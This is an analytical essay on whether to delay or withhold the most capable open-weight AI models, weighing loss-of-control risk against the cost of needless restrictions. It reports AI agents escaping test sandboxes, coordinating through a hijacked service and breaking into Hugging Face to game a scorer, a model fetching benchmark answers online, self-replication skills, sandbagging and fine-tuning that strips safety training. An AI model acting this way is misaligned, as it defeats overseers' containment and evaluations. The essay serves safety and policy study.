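# Restricting or Delaying the Highest-Risk Open-Weight AI Releases, and the Cost of Doing So by Mistake

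## What an open-weight release is, and what it means to delay or refuse one

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Companies in China, the United States and Europe publish such models, and nobody can recall one after publication. Some researchers therefore argue that developers should delay or withhold the most capable ones. Most of the debate is about misuse by criminals and hostile states. It is harder to decide what to do about a model that might contribute to a loss of human control over AI, given that holding back a model that would never have done so also has drawbacks.

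### Weights, downloads and hosts

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine what the model does with the text it receives. Developers train the model by running it over an enormous body of text and code and adjusting the weights, step by step, so that it predicts that material better. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe this process as very resource-intensive. The weights are valuable because anyone who has them can run the model without repeating the training.

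Amazon's Ergo, for example, was released on 1 December 2026 (Amazon, 2026). It has 1.1 trillion weights, which developers can download from Hugging Face, the website where most open models appear. Running them is harder. According to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, the default compressed version needs at least four GB300s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, and the full version needs sixteen chips. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes releasing a model from making it accessible for this reason. It estimates that the chips for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, cost $200,000 or more in early 2025. Few people own such a machine, but cloud companies rent them out, and the model's developer has no more control over a rented machine than over an owned one.

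Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples, which changes its weights. A community might do this to adapt a model to a language that commercial developers neglect. The same technique can also remove a model's trained refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, an old and fairly small model, for under $200 of computing. The largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. But once one skilled team has uploaded a version without safeguards, everybody else can download it.

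"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Without the data and the training code, outsiders cannot rebuild a model from scratch, but they can still run and alter it, so the weights are what matter for questions of control.

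With hosted access, the provider keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send requests through an app or an API (a programming interface) and receive answers, but they don't get a copy of the weights.

### The controls that publication ends

Because every request passes through the provider's machines, the provider can step in at any time. Toh and Jain list the controls this gives a host, and Tse and colleagues add filters and labels on the output. Almost none of them reach a copy on someone else's hardware:

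| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The provider can watch usage, notice anomalies and investigate abuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Rate limits | The provider caps how much each account can do | The user's hardware sets the only cap |
| Filters and labels | The provider screens requests and answers and can watermark the output | The user can switch these off |
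| Updates | A fix reaches all users at once | A fix reaches only those who choose to install it |
| Revoking access | The provider can cut off a user | There is no account to close |
| Withdrawal | The provider can shut the model down | The copy keeps working |

These losses affect only the copies that other people hold. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, still runs its own Kimi service and can police accounts there.

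*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats a list by Kapoor and colleagues of the benefits and losses of open-weight release. Access is broader, and customisation and local use are easier, but the developer cannot rescind access or moderate what people do. The benefits and losses have the same cause. A hospital can run a model on confidential records because the developer cannot see how it is used, and a criminal gang has the same privacy. That makes it hard to design a restriction that restores the developer's control without reducing the benefits.

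Hosts do not have perfect control either. Toh and Jain mention an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues used a provider's own fine-tuning service to remove a closed model's safety training. A host can at least detect this and cut the user off, though it may not notice in time.

Some safeguards remain after a model's weights are published. Developers can attach a licence. Amazon's licence for Ergo lets users run, fine-tune, modify and redistribute the model, subject to an acceptable-use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Such terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence forbade it. Tse and colleagues count filtering hazardous material out of the training data among the most durable defences available, because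 users cannot reactivate what the model never learned, though they can still supply the missing information in a prompt. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a much weaker defence. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found Z.AI's GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards) than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who host such a model themselves can circumvent the safeguards regardless.

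### Why a closed model keeps its options

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it can't take them back once they are published. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" and treat this as one of the defining features of managing their risks. If testers find a dangerous ability in a hosted model, the host can withdraw the model the same day. If they find it in a published model, the developer can't change or recall the copies others hold, so the response falls to the sites that distribute those copies, the companies that run them and whoever has to defend against them.

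Irreversibility is a good reason to delay a release when somebody will learn something from the delay. On its own, though, it would justify delaying every open release, because all of them are irreversible, including releases of models far too weak to matter. Delay is irreversible too, since researchers can't get back the months they spend without a model.

### From immediate publication to denial

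Between publishing today and never publishing there are several intermediate arrangements, and developers often combine them.

- Immediate publication: the weights go out on launch day, as Ergo's did.
- A fixed delay: the developer names a date. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, as Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported. A delay of this kind runs out whether or not anyone has learned anything in the meantime.
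- A delay until a stated condition holds: Z.AI kept back the weights of GLM-5.3 until it had completed its safety evaluations and release preparations, according to Tse and colleagues. Much depends on the wording here, since a vague condition can postpone a release for ever.
- Structured access: vetted people use the model under conditions, and the general public does not get the weights. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes a current case, Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards to organisations that pass its checks.
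- Hosted access only: the public can use the model, but always through a provider that holds the weights.
- Denial: the developer or a government decides against publishing the weights. The model may still run as a hosted service, so denial need not take it out of use.

A developer can also change the model before releasing it. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training of K3.1 Pro because, the company said, it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (The Indian Express, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

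Companies made all of these decisions themselves. A company can reverse such a decision at any time, and its competitors are not bound by it. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A government order binds every developer within the government's reach and carries penalties, and those developers can reasonably ask for reasons and a right of appeal. In October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools that find software vulnerabilities. The Indian Express reports that the draft cites dangers to critical infrastructure, defence industry and government systems, so its grounds are misuse and national security. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Toh and Jain propose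 that national AI safety institutes, rather than developers, set the criteria for who may obtain which class of model.

### Misuse, loss of control and the two possible mistakes

Moonshot was worried about hackers, a form of misuse, which is harm that a person intends and uses the model to cause. An example would be someone downloading GLM-5.2 and having it write an attack on a hospital's network. CAISI found that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop such exploits.

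In a loss of control, AI systems act outside anyone's control, and regaining control is very costly or impossible. This can happen without anyone intending it, so *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a malfunction, separate from malicious use. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes in its summary of the report that the risk remains hypothetical. An example would be a model that copies itself to servers its operators don't know about and keeps running there after they try to shut it down. Some small real incidents point in this direction, including one that was still a long way from a system people could not stop. Constantin recounts that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped a test sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and went online to find a benchmark's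 answers.

The distinction between misuse and loss of control matters because evidence for one is often weak evidence for the other. A test that shows a model helping hackers supports a restriction on grounds of misuse. It is evidence about loss of control only if combined with an argument about what the model would do with those skills when nobody is directing it. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse because they see "no substantial evidence" that it belongs there. One of the two organisations behind this judgement publishes open-weight models, which is a reason for some caution. But Tse and colleagues claim only that substantial evidence is missing, and they promise to add the risk if evidence turns up.

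For either danger, the quantity to estimate is the marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. For example, in Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version of K3.1 Pro trained without the data cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks. The release version solved 81%, and V4.1-Flash, a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, solved 85.7%. Going by this test alone, the filtered model gave hackers little that they could not already download, while the unfiltered one would have set a new high for open models. Nobody has independently checked Moonshot's figures. A known weakness of the marginal-risk method is that small increases in risk can add up to a large one if each release is compared only with the one before, as Tse and colleagues warn.

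A decision about a release can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a restriction on a model whose release would not have materially raised the risk of a loss of control. A false negative is the release of a model that does materially raise it. Both terms refer only to loss of control, so a delay that keeps a hacking tool from criminals and achieves nothing else is a false positive, even if it was a sensible way to prevent misuse. False positives are also hard to recognise afterwards, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the model had been released.

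### The leading open-weight models at the end of 2026

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model, 337, on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses to compare models over time. Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which is available only as a hosted service, had the highest score overall, 368, so open models trail the frontier by some months. Other developers of large open-weight models include Z.AI and DeepSeek in China, Mistral in France, and Meta and Nvidia in the United States. According to TecAdmin, the flagship models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba launched in November are all hosted only.

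"Highest-risk" can apply to only a few of the models in circulation. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025. Toh and Jain point out that a substantial share of the models on such sites are variants of a comparatively small number of base models. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models that approach or match the frontier in areas relevant to risk. They recommend only simplified evaluation and self-governance for releases well below the frontier.

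How few models that leaves depends on the test. In Amazon's own comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 35.7% on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing tasks, and Ergo scored 21.3%. No other open-weight model reached 6%, while the three leading closed models scored between 61% and 71%. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test in the same comparison, four open-weight models scored above 67%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model. A threshold on the science test would cover two open releases at most, while one on the software test might cover four or more.

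General ability is only a proxy for risk. Toh and Jain would also consider autonomy. They would move a system towards their most restricted class if it works for long periods with delegated authority, acquires resources or starts further agents, even if its capability scores alone would put it in a less restricted one. For loss of control in particular, autonomy seems a better indicator of risk than a leaderboard position.

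## How published weights could lead to a loss of control

No AI system has yet escaped human control for good, so the argument for restricting a release on this ground depends on a pathway, a chain of steps leading from the release to the outcome. For an open-weight model the chain looks roughly like this:

1. The model can work alone for long periods.
2. It has a tendency to act outside its instructions, which comes from its original training or from training that somebody adds later.
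3. Somebody runs it without taking precautions.
4. The model obtains computing power of its own and keeps running.
5. Nobody notices in time, or the people who notice can't stop it.

The outcome requires all five steps, so its probability is the product of their probabilities, each calculated assuming the earlier steps have happened. A safeguard that makes any one step ten times less likely therefore makes the outcome ten times less likely too. Publishing the weights barely affects some steps and makes others considerably easier.

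### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

The closest thing to a real example of the early steps is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. An agent is a model that uses software tools to take a series of actions with little or no human direction. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data, a "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without internet access and meant to keep them isolated from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents exploited flaws in a shared software service, turned it into a message board and used it to reach the internet.

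OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198. Many of them were broken. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task. The three investigators were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and an archive of the board, and counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

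Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate correct flags, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's scorer never made the check they were worried about, so the attack could not have improved their results.

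The model behind most of the attack was closed. In July, OpenAI (2026) described it as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. The intrusion is evidence of what a model at this level can do, and of what it may do when its task is impossible and nobody is watching. It is not an example of harm from open weights, but it is relevant to them because OpenAI expects some open models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

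### A capable model that goes beyond its instructions

Publishing a model's weights does not make the model more capable. Its ability to work alone comes from training, and that ability has risen quickly in both closed and open models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best models' success rate on software tasks that would take a person an hour or more rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025.

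After publication, outsiders fine-tune the model, write better scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and splits up its work) and sometimes bring out abilities nobody had found before. But people also write scaffolds for hosted models, so publication probably adds little at this step.

Open models may also lag further behind closed models on long tasks than on short ones. The institute estimated that they were about four months behind on a general index of ability and up to eight months behind on METR's measure of how long a task a model can finish. One possible explanation it gave was that open models struggle more with long tasks. Those figures date from 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has since beaten every closed model on at least one software engineering test, so the gap on long tasks may have shrunk.

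The tendency to act outside instructions doesn't depend on publication either, at least in its original form. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which large AI companies' agents escaped from a test, made up results or did something their users had not wanted. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites Kimi K3's escape from its test environment as a sign that open models can misbehave in the same way, though it relays other people's research and K3 did not break into anyone else's systems. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more and more often during a training run that contributed to its internal model. The training went on to reward this probing, which may partly explain what happened in July.

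Publishing a model's weights could matter because of the later training. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Toh and Jain describe the result as a drift between what a developer evaluates and what people run. The developer tests one model, and outsiders then create new versions by fine-tuning it, merging it with other models or connecting it to tools. The original test results don't carry over to these versions, and each new generation can drift further.

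This argument needs care because most of the experiments behind it measured whether the altered model would answer harmful requests. Refusing such requests is a safeguard against misuse, and a model that no longer refuses may still do exactly what its user asks, perhaps more readily. *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, is more relevant to loss of control. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then gave hostile or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. So narrow training can damage a model's behaviour broadly. However, the researchers saw this mostly in short conversations, and one of the models was the closed GPT-4o, which they altered through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Such accidents can therefore happen without publication, though publication makes them more numerous and harder for anyone to correct.

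### Operators who take no precautions

In July the careless operator was OpenAI, which had switched off its customer safeguards to measure its models' full hacking ability and wasn't monitoring the agents' written reasoning during the tests. OpenAI later found that the model's rate of attempts to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. It also estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both claims are OpenAI's own, made with hindsight, and the hundredfold figure comes from a single test.

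Even if the true figure is much smaller, it matters for open weights. A downloaded model has only the safeguards its operator builds, without the instructions, filters and monitors that a provider puts around a hosted model. A hospital or a bank that runs its own copy can read all of the model's reasoning and cut the model off from the internet, and might well be more careful than OpenAI was. But once the weights are published, nobody is in a position to insist that operators take such precautions.

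Publishing weights also increases the number of people who decide how a model is run. Suppose, for illustration, that each operator has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an agent escape their control. With a thousand independent operators, the chance that at least one lets an agent escape in a given year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real operators aren't independent, since they run the same model with the same faults, and the great majority will use it for routine work in which no agent could escape. Still, the risk depends more on the least careful operators than on the average one, and a wider release reaches less careful operators.

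Hosted models have reckless users too. In April 2023 an anonymous developer used OpenAI's hosted models to run an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It achieved nothing. If the developer meant it seriously, this was attempted misuse rather than a loss of control. But the provider of a hosted model has a chance to notice such use and close the account.

### Copying itself and finding somewhere to run

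To survive without its operator, an agent must get a copy of its weights, get hardware to run them on, and keep control of that hardware. Publishing the weights affects the first of these far more than the other two. An agent built on a closed model would have to steal its weights from the developer's servers. OpenAI's account of what happened in July doesn't indicate that its agents took their weights, which OpenAI has since encrypted. An agent built on Kimi K3 could download its weights from a public website.

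In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai made headlines by reporting that AI agents could replicate themselves. They instructed agents built on two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, to do so, and reported that the agents produced a separate working copy in 50% and 90% of trials respectively. They claimed that AI had crossed a "red line". Critics objected that the researchers had supplied the instruction and the tools, and that the agents copied files they could already access, on a machine they were already allowed to use. An ordinary script can do the same. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It confirmed that copying is easy when an agent has access to the weights, but it did not test the harder parts, such as gaining access to another machine.

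The UK AI Security Institute has tested some of those harder parts. Its benchmark, RepliBench, consists of 20 evaluations of the skills a model would need to replicate itself. They cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and persisting there. In one task the agent has to buy computing power from a simplified version of a cloud provider, and in another it has to pass the identity checks that financial services require. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

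That is a steep rise, but the figures come from simplified tasks in a controlled setting. The institute thought the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several such actions in a row without anyone noticing. The models were good at the early stages, getting money and computing power, but weak at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. They were also following the testers' instructions, and the institute had no evidence of any model trying to replicate spontaneously. But the newest models in the report date from October 2025, so it may well understate what the models of late 2026 can do.

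An agent can also have a high average success rate across the stages and still be unlikely to complete them all. If it had a 60% chance at each of four stages, and the stages were independent, it would get through all four only 13% of the time. Publishing the weights would remove the need to steal them, leaving three stages and raising the chance to about 22%. These probabilities are made up and the chain is simplified, but they illustrate the direction and rough size of the effect. If the agent could never have stolen a closed model's weights, publication would make a much larger difference.

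In a 2024 analysis of rogue replication, METR researchers asked whether a population of future AI agents could earn money, acquire hardware and avoid being shut down. They found no decisive barrier to such a population growing large. Their analysis was theoretical, and they didn't claim that any existing model could do this.

### Hardware as a barrier

Hardware is the best reason to doubt that an open model could soon sustain and copy itself without human help. Moonshot reportedly recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for Kimi K3. At an assumed rent of $3 per accelerator per hour, 64 would cost about $4,600 a day. A rogue copy would have to earn or steal that much every day to keep running, and each further copy would cost the same again. It would also be hard to hide, because a cloud company is likely to know something about a customer who rents 64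 data-centre accelerators.

This rules out some popular scenarios. A model of K3's size can't spread across home computers like an ordinary virus, and a hobbyist can't leave one running unattended in a garage. It also greatly slows the growth of any rogue population. Tse and colleagues conclude that it concentrates the misuse risk from the largest open models among well-resourced actors.

There are several things it doesn't rule out:

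- The first copy needs no rent of its own if a company is already running the model on its own cluster. A careless company with 64 accelerators meets the third step of the pathway, and the agent begins with the hardware in place.
- The recommendation probably assumes many users who want quick answers. The compressed version of Ergo, for instance, needs only four data-centre chips. One slow copy of K3 may need far fewer than 64 accelerators.
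- An agent doesn't have to run the weights itself. Cloud companies that serve open models sell access by the request, and an agent with money could buy it like any other customer. In that case a host is back in the picture and can cut it off, provided that it notices.
- An intruder can hijack hardware instead of renting it. In July OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. That cluster ran virtual machines, and OpenAI doesn't describe the agents using it to run models, but the same skills might work on a cluster that has the right chips.

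The hardware barrier also falls over time. The UK AI Security Institute notes that the cost of developing a system with a given level of ability has historically fallen quickly, as algorithms and computing efficiency improved. If a model that fits on one machine can eventually do what K3 does on 64 accelerators, hardware requirements will no longer limit who can use that level of ability. They will limit access only to abilities that still need the largest models.

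### Noticing and stopping it

OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, eight days after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In late May, a team at the company had seen an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't realise how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own systems and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

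OpenAI was slow to notice the intrusion, even though it is a well-funded developer and was running its own model on its own machines. Once it noticed, it could still end the episode by stopping the test runs, deactivating the model and restricting access to its weights. Much of the activity had already died down on 12 July, when many agents' runs ended for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. The intrusion, which OpenAI calls a "warning shot", falls short of a loss of control because the agents depended on OpenAI's machines the whole time.

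If the model's weights had been published, no single owner could have switched it off everywhere. Somebody would have had to trace each rogue copy and get the owner of the hardware to act. This might be quick for a copy at a large cloud company, but it could be very slow for copies on hijacked servers in several countries, and the weights would remain available to anybody who wanted to start another. Of the five steps, publication most clearly raises the risk at this last one and at the copying of weights. Publication also helps defenders, since Hugging Face used open models of its own to investigate the attack, but defenders can't use those models to recall the weights.

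### Does openness make a loss of control more likely?

The dispute is partly about who would lose control first. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, restates an argument its author made on the forum LessWrong in early 2025. The author argues that however well a company such as Anthropic controls its own systems, this does nothing about powerful open models run by many operators who take few or no precautions. The author considers open-source AI an important public good and does not support regulating it today, but objects that nobody has a plan.

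One answer is that a loss of control will happen first at the laboratories, because their internal models are ahead of anything public. The events of 2026 fit this view quite well. The serious intrusion came from an unreleased model at a leading company, and the one reported escape by an open model, Kimi K3, was much milder. The risk this year is probably greater from OpenAI's internal models than from the models anyone can download from Hugging Face.

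The laboratories-first argument gives good reason to expect the danger to appear in the laboratories first, but little reason to think it will stay there. The essay puts open models six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. Counting from July 2026, that would bring an open model with similar abilities between January and July 2027, or somewhat later, since OpenAI's internal model was ahead of what it had released. By then OpenAI may have fixed the faults in its own models and test environments, but those fixes won't reach an operator who has never heard of them.

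Another answer is that better-controlled systems will defend everyone against the rest. The essay quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and thinks a minor laboratory might publish the equivalent of its February 2027 model in 2028. By then, he argues, "an army of superintelligences" would be at work in the economy and the military, and would find and stop a terrorist group that used the open model to build a bioweapon. He adds that he isn't confident. His example is about misuse, but the same reasoning would apply to an AI agent that had escaped human control.

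The essay objects that such a defence would require worldwide surveillance, which few AI leaders advocate and no country could impose alone. The objection has some force for bioweapons, because the work can be done in a private laboratory, but it is weaker for a loss of control. An agent that wants to spread must rent hardware or break into it. Cloud companies and victims can detect that, as Hugging Face did, without watching every user of every open model. Kokotajlo's argument has a different weakness because it depends on a very large lead. At the end of 2026 the lead is a matter of months, and the strongest systems are not protecting everyone's servers. Defenders who are slightly ahead may still win most of the time, but intruders were on dozens of Hugging Face's machines before it shut them out.

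Tse and colleagues are more sceptical, since they see too little evidence to count loss of control among the risks that open release makes worse. They are right about the evidence. Nobody has compared how often the same model escapes in open and hosted form, and the worst known incident involved a closed model. But this lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, because the comparison would be very hard to make. Tse and colleagues themselves call the monitoring of published models underdeveloped, and a small escape on a private server could easily go unreported. A large escape would be harder to miss, so the lack of any report is some evidence that none has happened.

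Other parts of their framework also suggest the opposite. They list misalignment, in which a model's goals differ from those its developers intended, as a source of danger, and say that open-weight release widens every category of source. They describe fine-tuning that accidentally degrades safeguards, and fixes that never reach downstream copies. They classify both as accidents and don't connect them to loss of control, though both make steps in the pathway more likely. Loss of control is one of the red lines they adopt from an earlier framework to mark outcomes that nobody should accept. A developer following their rules would suspend the open release of a model that crossed that line, even without evidence that openness made the danger worse.

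## What evidence would justify acting against a particular model

Nobody has shown that open-weight release in general makes a loss of control more likely. But developers and regulators decide about one model at a time, and they can learn a good deal about each one before its weights are released. Few people would object to holding back a model that posed a severe and credible risk, though people disagree about what evidence would show that a model poses one.

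### Severe and credible

Severity depends on how much damage the outcome would do and whether anyone could undo it. Existing definitions use very different scales. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, according to the extracts in METR's survey of twelve companies' policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

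Such figures suit an attack, which happens and then ends. A loss of control might do little damage on its first day and still be a disaster, because nobody can end it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". By that wording alone, an agent that ignored its operator for ten minutes until somebody unplugged it would qualify, so a definition needs to account for both scale and reversibility. If copies of a model spread over hijacked servers in several countries and reappeared as fast as the owners deleted them, that would be a severe outcome even before anyone got hurt. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face would not be a severe loss of control, since OpenAI could end it by stopping its own test runs.

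A risk is credible for a particular model if somebody has shown that all five steps of the pathway hold for it, from the model's ability to work alone to the defenders' failure to stop it. Testers can examine the model's abilities and behaviour directly. Whether careless people will run it and whether defenders will catch it depend on conditions outside the model, so those steps need other evidence, such as how much hardware the model needs and how closely cloud companies watch their customers.

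The best evidence for acting against a model is that it completed several steps towards a harmful outcome in a row, in a realistic setting. A simplified test of one step is weaker evidence, and the behaviour of a similar model is weaker still. Because the outcome requires every step, a high hacking score isn't enough if there is no sign that the model oversteps without being told to.

Few company policies asked for anything like this at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind's came closest, with an illustrative threshold for a model that understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that the company cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control. xAI required a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK before releasing a model. That rate is easy to measure, but it does not reliably predict whether a model will try to escape. Meta and Nvidia, two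 American publishers of large open-weight models, did not list loss of control among the threats they covered. Some of these policies have changed since.

### Whether a restriction would help

Even a severe and credible risk doesn't settle the matter, because a restriction might do nothing about it. Three more questions bear on that:

- Does publication add to the risk? The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus on judging openness by marginal risk. If an open model with the same abilities and the same bad habits is already on Hugging Face, holding back another changes little.
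- Would a lesser measure do? A developer might fix the problem in training, or give cloud companies a way to recognise rogue copies. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay against restrictions, accepts them only where nobody can reduce an unacceptable risk by cheaper means.
- What would a delay accomplish? Somebody should be able to name what people will know, or will have done, at the end of the delay. "More time for safety" is not an answer, but "time to repeat the escape tests on the retrained model" is.

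No developer or government applies these five questions as a set. They combine ideas that appear separately in company policies, the literature on marginal risk and arguments against restriction, and someone else might reasonably combine those ideas differently.

### Testing the worst version others could make

A host can test a closed model as customers will use it, with its instructions, filters and monitoring in place. Tse and colleagues argue that the developer of an open model must instead measure the most capability a well-resourced outsider could get from the weights by training them further. Ordinary tests, in which someone types a request and reads the answer, give only a lower limit on that capability.

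OpenAI ran a prominent test of this kind before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, as such an attacker would, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

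Researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another for hacking, on 264 puzzles in which the solver must break into software or crack a code to find a hidden string.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. It scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on every in-house biology test except one, where it led by one point. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and beat the open model DeepSeek R1 by about 3 to 5 points.

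The hacking version barely improved. Its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of those puzzles would take 367 attempts at each. On five simulated networks, where an attacker must chain many actions together, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level in both fields, so it concluded that gpt-oss added little risk and published it.

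Wallace and colleagues list most of the study's weaknesses themselves. Their software for running the model was simple and their training data was limited, so a determined attacker might have got more capability out of gpt-oss. They also did not give rival open models the same training, so the comparison understates what those rivals can do and overstates how much gpt-oss added. Still, they altered the model and measured the result, whereas most developers at the time only reported how often the unaltered model refused.

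### What a loss-of-control version would require

OpenAI's misuse study tested biology and hacking skills that a malicious person might exploit, so it provides little evidence about what gpt-oss would do on its own initiative. OpenAI's framework also tracked a third danger, AI self-improvement, which is more closely related to loss of control. Wallace and colleagues left self-improvement out of the study because the model was not close to the framework's threshold and a little more training was unlikely to get it there.

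That was reasonable for gpt-oss. Most of its failures in the hacking tests happened because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. A model with those weaknesses would not keep itself running for long without an operator. The leading open models of late 2026 are much better agents, so their developers can't use the same reason to skip the question.

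An equivalent study would need different methods for testing abilities and behaviour. OpenAI's approach can be reused for abilities. Testers would do their best to train the model to earn money, rent machines, copy itself and survive deletion, then ask it to do all of this in one continuous run, because separate scores for each skill are weak evidence of whether it can complete the whole sequence.

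To assess a model's behaviour, testers need to know how often it oversteps after the kinds of training that ordinary users do. Pushing it as far as possible would be a mistake. If testers reward a model for escaping, it will learn to try to escape, and they will have shown only that a malicious person could build an escaping agent, which is a misuse risk. They might instead make fifty variants, some fine-tuned for customer service, coding or role-play and some merged with other models, and give each of them long tasks, including impossible ones. They would have to run the variants without a provider's instructions and monitoring, because many downstream operators will do the same. To estimate the marginal risk, they would also have to put the best existing open model through the same procedure.

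Such testing would be expensive. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* singles out tests that alter a model as hard to run at scale because of the computing they need. The testing would also be dangerous. The intrusion into Hugging Face began as a test, and a test of escape skills would need much better isolation than OpenAI had.

### How test results can mislead

Some errors make a model look safer than it is. Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. OpenAI's framework listed "sandbagging", when a model performs differently in a safety test than in reality, as a subject for research rather than a danger it already tracked.

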